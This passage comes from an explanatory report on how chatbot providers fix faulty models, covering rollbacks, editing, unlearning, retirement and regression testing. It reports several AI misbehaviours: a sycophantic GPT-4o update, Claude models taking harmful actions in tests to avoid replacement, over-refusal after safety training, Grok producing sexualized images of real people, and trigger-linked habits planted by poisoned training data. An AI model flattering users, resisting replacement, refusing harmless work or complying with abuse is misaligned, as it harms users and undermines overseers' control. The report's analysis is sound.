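where $T$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a number list and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 if it mentions Michael. In the poisoned data both are always 1, so training fixes only the sum $a + b$. The researchers argue that training then tends to load the habit onto the task, which makes $a$ large and $b$ small. Asked for a short story by Michael, the model shows little of the habit, because $T$ is 0. The clean examples are number lists without Michael and without the habit, so they push $a$ toward zero, and $b$ has to account for everything. The model has now learned to speak German to Michael.

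This happens only when the bad examples share a feature that the clean ones lack. When the researchers removed the name from the poisoned lists, the effect disappeared. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the bad data, as a company's corrections naturally would. If most of a chatbot's bad medical examples came from conversations with memory switched on, thousands of good examples without memory might teach it to give bad advice only to users who have memory on. Nobody has tested that case, and most of these experiments used small models, but the results show that a company can't judge a batch of training examples by testing it on its own.

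The goblin habit, by contrast, spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. Much like Michael's name, that prompt was present whenever OpenAI gave the reward and absent from other training. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used reinforcement learning and then reused the answers in training. Still, a provider can't assume that a bad habit will stay tied to its trigger or that it will spread.

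### Editing a single fact

When a complaint concerns a false statement about one person, retraining seems clumsy. Model editing is meant to change a single fact directly in the weights. If it had worked well enough, OpenAI could have corrected what ChatGPT associated with Brian Hood instead of blocking his name.

Meng, Bau and colleagues described the best-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They scrambled the name in a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in," then restored the model's internal activity one place at a time to see where the right answer came back. The decisive places were mostly in the model's middle layers. They treated one of these layers as a lookup table, a matrix $W$ that turns a key $k$, standing for the Eiffel Tower, into a value, standing for what the model knows about it. To put in a new value $v$, they changed the matrix as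 little as possible. Leaving out a correction for other common keys, the edit is:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the edit succeeds for that key. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts in proportion to the overlap between $k$ and $k'$. Retraining causes the same kind of spillover on a larger scale.

Editing a fact also doesn't reliably update the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to say that someone has moved to a new country, for example, its answer about that person's head of government should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The leading methods failed to make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual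 and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied one edit after another to the same model, which slowly lost earlier edits and other knowledge, then abruptly broke down. All three studies used models much smaller than today's chatbots, and later methods may hold up better. But a provider that used editing to resolve thousands of complaints about false statements would need to edit its model repeatedly in the same way.

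Editing would not help Ruth much. Her chatbot may have stored the fact that stopping epilepsy tablets is dangerous and agreed with her anyway, in which case there was no false entry to replace. Adding or subtracting internal patterns, as Wang and colleagues did, comes closer to what she needs, because those patterns control how a model behaves. Vetter and colleagues restored nearly normal behavior in misaligned models by adjusting single patterns, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating patterns weakened by bad training can also work. But in OpenAI's experiments, pushing a pattern far enough to change the model's behavior sometimes made its answers incoherent or cut them off.

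### Removing one person's data

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as one person's private messages. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, so unlearning matters for redress as well as for fixing the model.

The certain way to make a model forget something is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning, which is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods continue training the existing model. They may reverse the sign of the fine-tuning update to make the unwanted text less probable, while training on other text to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The company has to push hard enough that the model forgets the text, but not so hard that it gets worse at other things.

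*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can be made to forget specific things it has learned. The researchers taught a model 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, whose lives it could not have read about elsewhere. They then tried to make it forget some of the authors and compared it with a model that had never learned about those authors. None of the methods they tried made the model forget effectively.

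A model may also stop giving an answer without losing the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could infer from the first group. For knowledge from the models' original training, this brought back 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Suppressing the answer may be enough for a person who wants ChatGPT to stop repeating a rumor, since people who only chat with the model may never see the difference. It is not enough if the company releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because others can then bring the information back.

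Clarke and colleagues found that the same 5,000 number lists had no visible effect in one training set and a strong effect in another. The effect of one person's data on a model therefore depends on the rest of the training set. This makes the aim of removing that effect harder to define, because there may be no separate piece to take out.

### From a written rule to a trained model

A challenge may also lead a provider to change its written rules. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people and leaves out training methods because they change. Staff therefore have to turn a new clause into examples, reward criteria or tests, and may need different techniques for a change of tone than for a safety rule.

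OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, took part without reading the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

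OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed details the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

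OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, quotes one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but the company postponed this until it had done more research and product work.

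There is a good argument for OpenAI's caution about political targeting. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a persuasive letter that looks harmless when sent to one voter may be harmful when sent to a million. The exercise's weakness is that OpenAI alone decided which preferences to set aside and never asked participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate.

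OpenAI published its results on August 27, 2025, and updated the Model Spec 16 days later, on September 12. It is much less clear when the models changed. OpenAI's release notes for the next eleven months list updates to its models' tone, handling of distress and search results, but none that concerns political content. The models may have needed little change. OpenAI separates changes of principle from clarifications, where people wanted something that the rules already intended but did not say clearly. If GPT-5 was already willing to write a campaign speech for any party, the new sentence in the Model Spec only described what it did.

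Sometimes a company changes a model before it updates the published rules for the model's behavior. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. It did not extend the self-harm section of its Model Spec to delusions and mania until October 27. A person who had complained that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's delusions would have found no sign of the change in the Model Spec in mid-October.

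## Rollback and withdrawal

Retraining a chatbot takes time, so if an earlier version behaved better, the company can restore it, which is called a rollback. If the company has no better version, it can suspend the feature that causes the problem and keep the rest of the chatbot running. It can also retire a model, permanently ending access to it.

### What each measure requires

To roll back a model, the company must have kept the earlier version's weights and have enough computers to run it for all its users. This is easier when the two versions are the same size, because the old one can run on the new one's machines. The earlier version must also have been acceptable. If Ruth's chatbot had been encouraging people to distrust their doctors for a year, every version stored during that year would do the same. Going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.1 would have reduced OpenAI's goblin problem but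 not ended it.

The main advantage of a rollback over retraining is that the company doesn't need to know what went wrong, only that the fault was absent or milder before a certain date.

A suspension works only if the company can separate the faulty function from everything else. It can give image generation its own switch, but not a habit of agreeing with people, since that habit may appear in any answer.

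Retirement is technically the simplest of these measures, because the company stops running the model. Developers who built software on it must switch to another model first, or their requests will fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises them at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new uses of feedback and memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they apparently weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

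OpenAI had reviewed the combined model in four ways. Automated tests of math, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones. Experienced staff talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off, though none identified flattery as the problem. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares it with the old one, and those users seemed to like the new model.

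OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against its users' approval, sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as did the new reward signal that OpenAI suspected of contributing to the problem. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, training on those clicks produces more flattery, and a test that counts them will score the flattering model higher. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

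By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. Willison (2025) published the old and new wording, which a hacker known for extracting prompts had obtained. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe," and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and that the company had since found an "antidote." OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. If the company had relied on the first explanation, it might have changed only the prompt.

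OpenAI began rolling back the GPT‑4o update on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it had restored the earlier version and was still testing other fixes. It published a fuller but still tentative account of the causes on May 2.

A rollback undoes the good changes along with the bad ones. Each update to GPT-4o was a single model that combined many adjustments, so when OpenAI rolled back an update to remove the flattery, it also lost any improvements in how the model used memory or recent information. To restore them safely, the company would have to work out which changes had caused the flattery, a task the rollback had let it postpone.

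The restored version wasn't free of flattery either. OpenAI described it only as "more balanced," and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) quotes Sanmi Koyejo, who leads research on trustworthy AI at Stanford, as saying that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that a company trying to stop a model from flattering people might only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice.

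The rollback also did nothing about earlier conversations. Suppose a woman with epilepsy stopped taking her tablets on April 26 because the updated model had praised the idea. If she had a seizure a week later, as Ruth did, it would have been on May 3, four days after OpenAI finished the rollback. There was time to warn her, but none of the steps OpenAI announced involved contacting people who had used the flattering version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so finding her would have meant running a classifier over an enormous number of conversations and dealing with its false alarms. If she had reopened the same conversation, the earlier praise would still have been part of the restored model's input.

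OpenAI did promise to change how it releases models. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It would add a test for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce even subtle updates, which it had not done with this one, and describe their known limitations. The company also promised a choice of default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy, whose reward signal led to the goblins.

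### Images of people in Gemini

Google had to withdraw a feature in February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to its chatbot, Gemini. Some of the images showed historical figures as the wrong race. Elon Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed the image feature's failures on two errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular period in history. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

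Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Rolling back was hardly an option because the feature was so new that it had no good earlier version. The suspension ended the false historical pictures, but it also ended the pictures of football players, which Gemini may have been drawing well. It made things worse for anyone whose complaint was that Gemini refused harmless requests.

In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying customers. Google had improved its tests and had staff try to provoke bad results. It still blocked realistic pictures of identifiable individuals and all pictures of minors. Free users began to get the feature in early 2025. In *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, Li found it on only some of the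 accounts checked. Free users had gone without it for about a year, after having it for three weeks.

Raghavan promised that Google would act when it found a problem, but not that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive images. Like OpenAI, Google could not guarantee non-repetition.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Withdrawing a model can itself prompt a challenge. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period, and Willison noted that existing GPT-4o chats would open in GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, upvoted 10,000 times, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed to bring the model back for paying users. All of them could select it again by August 12, and Altman promised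 "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

The users' victory lasted only six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The table draws on Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the list of shutdowns OpenAI maintains for developers.

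| Date | Change | Who could still use a version of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT | Developers |
| August 12, 2025 | OpenAI had restored it in ChatGPT | Paying users and developers |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT | Business, enterprise and education customers, in customized chatbots only, and developers |
| February 17, 2026 | OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's | The same customers, and developers using older versions |
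| April 3, 2026 | Access through customized chatbots ended | Developers using older versions |
| January 14, 2027 (planned) | The last two versions from 2024 close | Possibly developers who pay for dedicated computers |

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January 2027 closure. Its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster closure, and it did not explain the shorter period in the notice.

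The February 17 change matters most to people who were attached to the model. Wu points out that OpenAI never published a fixed, dated copy of GPT-4o's later version. The newest copy available to developers dates from November 2024. So once access through customized chatbots ended on April 3, OpenAI no longer offered the public the GPT-4o people had used in 2025.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. It had also used user feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customize. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), petitioners disputed the 0.1 percent figure, arguing that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. Even 0.1 percent is a large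 number of people. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, it would be 100,000.

Those users lost different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the August 2025 protest. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work, about 27 percent described an emotional attachment, and some described both. One user had built a creative business around the model and lost it without notice. Lai concluded that people objected especially to having the choice taken from them, and that this turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. However, the study can show only that language about lost choice and language about rights occurred together, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

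Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted them by theme. The posts discussed changes to GPT-4o's behavior as well as access to it. But both researchers collected posts under the campaign's own hashtag, so neither study can show how many people were glad that GPT-4o was withdrawn.

Critics of GPT-4o had good reason to welcome its retirement. It was the model in the flattery scandal, and families were suing OpenAI over it. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon, in a post that later disappeared. OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for the retirement, but the decision gave these critics much of what they wanted by taking away what the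 other group had won in August.

Some attached users may have lost something that was harming them, and more time with GPT-4o would not have helped them. But that does little to justify the loss for people who used it for work, or for the autistic users who, according to 量子位, relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved when a companion chatbot's personality changed. So even an update that fixes a fault may hurt someone who had grown used to the old behavior.

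OpenAI had tried a compromise. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. GPT-4o remained available for ordinary tasks but had a smaller role in the conversations that most worried its critics. Many of its defenders cared most about those same conversations, and they started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it.

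Their demands have since become more modest. The main petition, which asks OpenAI to keep the model available, had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

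### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing the weights would have given the campaigners a model that OpenAI could never take away. A model's weights are files, and once a company posts them, anyone can copy and share them and run the model on their own or rented computers. The model works without contacting the company. The company can delete its own page, publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it cannot find or switch off the copies people have already made.

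The legal permission is hard to withdraw too. The coalition asked for the Apache 2.0 license, which gives people a perpetual and irrevocable right to use and modify the work as long as they follow its terms. A court might order a large hosting company to stop offering a model, but it could hardly reach every private copy.

A published model also arrives without the provider's system prompt and classifiers. Whoever runs it decides which protections to add and can train it further in any direction. If OpenAI had released the weights of its April 25 update on the day it launched, the rollback would have changed only ChatGPT. A pharmacy app running on a downloaded copy would have kept giving people flattering answers about their medication until its operator replaced the model.

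The coalition argued that release would be safe because in 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Those ratings do not address the main objection, that the model flattered people and encouraged some of them to rely on it too much. If OpenAI published the model, it could not withdraw it if more such harm came to light. But publishing would let outsiders examine the 2025 version that the complaints were about, which they cannot do now, and would prevent the company from taking the model away from users whenever it likes.

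### Weights in storage

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and keep a report, though it does not promise to act on the model's preferences. Its reasons include the loss to users and researchers when a model is retired, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced.

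Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights does not include keeping the models available to users. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Each model needs its own weights loaded on machines that stand ready even when few people are using it. Suppose a set of machines costs $100 an hour and can serve 10,000 people at once. The hourly cost per user is one cent with 10,000 users and a dollar with 100. Storing the weights costs very little by comparison, so the promise to preserve them is easy to keep.

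Claude Opus 3 is the only retired model that Anthropic has kept available. The company retired it on January 5, 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still select it and developers can request access to it. Anthropic chose it because many users and researchers were especially fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models. It retired seven more between February and November 2026, and developers' requests to them through Anthropic now fail.

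Preserved weights make a later rollback possible and can also serve as evidence. Suppose Ruth's chatbot had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on November 30, 2026. Anthropic could reload the model, give it her transcript and see how often it encouraged her to stop the tablets, but Ruth could not force the company to run this test. Anthropic's preservation commitment covers only the weights, and reproducing what she saw would also take the system prompt, the classifiers and her chatbot's memory as they were on those evenings.

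## Regressions and testing whether a fix worked

If the company that runs Ruth's chatbot has kept the faulty model, it can replay her transcript to both that model and the repaired one to see whether the fix works on her conversation. To find out what else the fix changed, the company has to give both models many other prompts and compare the answers one by one.

### Counting what an update breaks

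A regression is something the chatbot did rightly before a fix and does wrongly after it. Total scores can hide regressions because repairs cancel them out. If the company tests both models on 1,000 prompts and the number of good answers rises from 900 to 930, this is one way it could have happened:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
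| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update repaired 70 answers and broke 40, but the score shows only the net gain of 30 answers. The same gain could come with no new failures, or with as many as 70 if the new model fixed every old mistake.

Researchers call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The measure comes from work on image recognition by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Their negative flip rate is the share of all $N$ test items that flip this way:

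$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\text{old answer } i \text{ right, new answer } i \text{ wrong})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for each item where the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percent. Some researchers instead divide by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4 percent. The two rates can differ a lot when the old model was often wrong.

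*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) applies the idea to language and also measures the share of the new model's errors that the update caused. In this example, that share is 40 out of 70, or 57 percent, so most of the new model's mistakes are ones that users did not face before.

Those 40 new failures may do more harm than the 70 repairs do good. People who know a chatbot gets something wrong have probably stopped asking it about that, but people who relied on a correct answer get no warning that it has changed.

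### How much changes between versions

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small models that anyone can download. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but missed 365 (29 percent) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On a set of school math problems, it missed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

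Some of the loss on the exam is probably due to chance. The models had to choose an option without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 was right only about 41 percent of the time, so some of its correct answers must have been guesses that the next version would not necessarily repeat.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate luck from real change by asking models 2,000 questions from one exam, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but while 11.0 percent of the questions became reliably easier for the model, 10.3 percent became reliably harder. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 12.7 percent of questions became reliably harder, and law was the subject where performance fell. The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker, because shuffling the version labels at random could produce as many losses.

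Cacioli also checked how well the usual method of asking each question once would have worked on the Llama models. It would have missed 179 of the 425 questions where the model's behavior had reliably changed. It would also have reported 329 changes, a quarter of which were noise. Asking each question three times would have made the comparison fairly reliable, so a tester can avoid most of this problem with little extra work.

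These models are much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports a narrower test that included commercial models. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared their grades with human ones, using the same instructions for each version.

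| Update | Judgments that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the older model's correct judgments, but they match the reported accuracy figures only as shares of all judgments. GPT-4o mini was right about 58 percent of the time, so GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the judgments its predecessor had got right. Flash Lite regressed on 5.7 percent even though its overall score went up.

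The 28 percent figure depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers had the models score each passage against a list of specific questions, the same update broke only 11.5 percent of the judgments. A company that has fixed a problem by adding a line to its system prompt therefore has to test that line again with every new version of the model, because it may stop working.

Going back to an old version can also cause regressions. Replacing Llama 3.1 with Llama 3 turned 21.8 percent of judgments from right to wrong, about three times as many as the original upgrade did. This is unsurprising, since Llama 3.1 was much better at the task.

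Providers can try to limit regressions during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that improves the new model while requiring the negative flip rate to stay at zero or below a fixed cap. In practice, developers approximate this by also training the new model to imitate the old one. Other methods keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest tenth of prompts back to the old model, accuracy clearly improved in only one of three cases.

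All of these methods treat the old model's behavior as worth preserving, but after a successful challenge, some of it isn't. If the company trained Ruth's repaired chatbot to stay close to the faulty one, it would have to leave conversations about medicines out of that training, and perhaps every conversation in which the old model was too agreeable.

### Refusing too much after safety training

Training a model to refuse one kind of request may also make it refuse harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, using the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The deception is harmful, but the request also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video." A model trained to refuse the whole request can learn to associate those phrases with refusing.

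Researchers took a version of Llama 3 that would answer almost anything and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. To keep it helpful, they mixed in about 22,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers. The training worked against harmful requests, but the model then refused 95.75 percent of the school math problems in one test, where it had previously refused none.

Replacing the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 chosen ones nearly solved that problem. The researchers made these by removing only the harmful part of the harmful requests, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet became a request to open one legally. Refusals of math problems fell to 0.99 percent. Protection weakened slightly, with attacks succeeding 2 to 8 percent of the time instead of at most 1.4 percent. The model still refused 59 percent of a harder set of harmless prompts.

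Examples that closely resembled the bad ones taught the model which feature mattered, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, but here that feature was the harm itself. A company correcting Ruth's chatbot would want examples about stopping epilepsy tablets, along with others about missed doses, side effects and storage.

A test for over-refusal that only counts refusals will rank a model that refuses nothing as the best. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research questions, therefore includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time, and gives each one to every model five times. Anyone who checks a fix for over-refusal also needs prompts that the model should refuse, just as a check of a fix for harmful answers needs harmless prompts.

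Providers' own reports show regressions both in refusing harmful requests and in answering harmless ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a long account of the model's tests, Anthropic reported that in its coding tool the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded undesirably to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

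The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the case closest to Ruth's. Anthropic found some regressions in how the models responded to people talking about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt on Claude's website. That fix would not apply to products other developers build on the models.

The size of a regression also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole product. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score fell to 55.56 percent, and its rank from second to 94th, when testers counted the safeguards' refusals as failures. A user's experience would be somewhere in between, because the product reroutes many blocked questions.

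### Checking a fix from outside

Ruth cannot run the old model beside the new one. She can check the company's promise only by typing messages into the product and reading the replies. She can still learn a good deal this way if she starts before the fix arrives.

She needs the exact wording of the promise, because no test could show that a promise as vague as "we have improved how the chatbot discusses medicines" was broken. She should write her test messages in advance, send each one several times, and save the replies with their dates. Some should be harmless questions about medicines that the chatbot already answers well. A few tests should be long conversations like her own, since Dubiński and colleagues found that simple questions can miss the bad behavior. After the fix, she should send the same messages again, first from an account with memory off and then from one with memory on.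 She should also keep some messages private so that the company can't adjust the chatbot to them.

Someone who starts testing after the fix can find out whether the bad behavior persists but not how much it has decreased. Reuters' test of Grok, the best-documented outside test of a promised fix, had this problem.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found as many as 6,700 an hour on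 one day in late December.

The complaints were loud and quick, and by January 3 a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal" (Fortune, 2026). "Spicy" was xAI's name for a mode that allowed more sexual content.

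On January 9, X limited the image-editing feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people. On January 14, X announced stronger restrictions, described in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X would block users everywhere from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, but would block newly generated images of that kind only where they are illegal.

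Officials mostly welcomed the announcement. The British regulator Ofcom called it "a welcome development" but continued its investigation, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission was more cautious and announced an investigation of X on January 26.

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, February 3, 2026) describes how nine reporters in the United States and Britain tested the restrictions using fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One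 reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child, and it still produced the pictures.

Reuters then asked xAI for comment and ran a second batch on January 27 and 28. This time Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, which shows that a provider can build a chatbot that refuses them. xAI answered detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

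Reuters found that, with the restrictions in place, Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of images, though the chatbot still made them on request. Whether X had fixed the problem therefore depended on where someone looked and how they read X's promise, since Reuters understood the global restriction to cover only Grok's public posts.

### Did Grok improve between the two tests?

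Grok's rate of compliance fell from 82 percent to 67 percent, which looks like progress. Reuters could not tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. A standard calculation shows that chance is a reasonable explanation:

$$z = \frac{0.818-0.674}{\sqrt{0.755\times 0.245\times\left(\frac{1}{55}+\frac{1}{43}\right)}} \approx 1.6$$

The numerator is the difference between the two rates. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference if the true rate were the same both times, calculated with the combined rate of 0.755 for all 98 attempts. If Grok had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty, which takes a $z$ of about 2. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3.

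Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats all the attempts as independent. They came from nine people, and some were follow-up requests in the same conversation, where one compliant answer makes another more likely. Reuters would have needed about 140 independent attempts in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

Sending the same prompts both times would also have helped, since some requests are simply harder to refuse than others. The tester can then ignore the prompts whose result stayed the same and compare the $b$ that improved with the $c$ that got worse:

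$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For the 1,000 prompts at the start of this section, that is $(70-40)/\sqrt{110}$, or about 2.9, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

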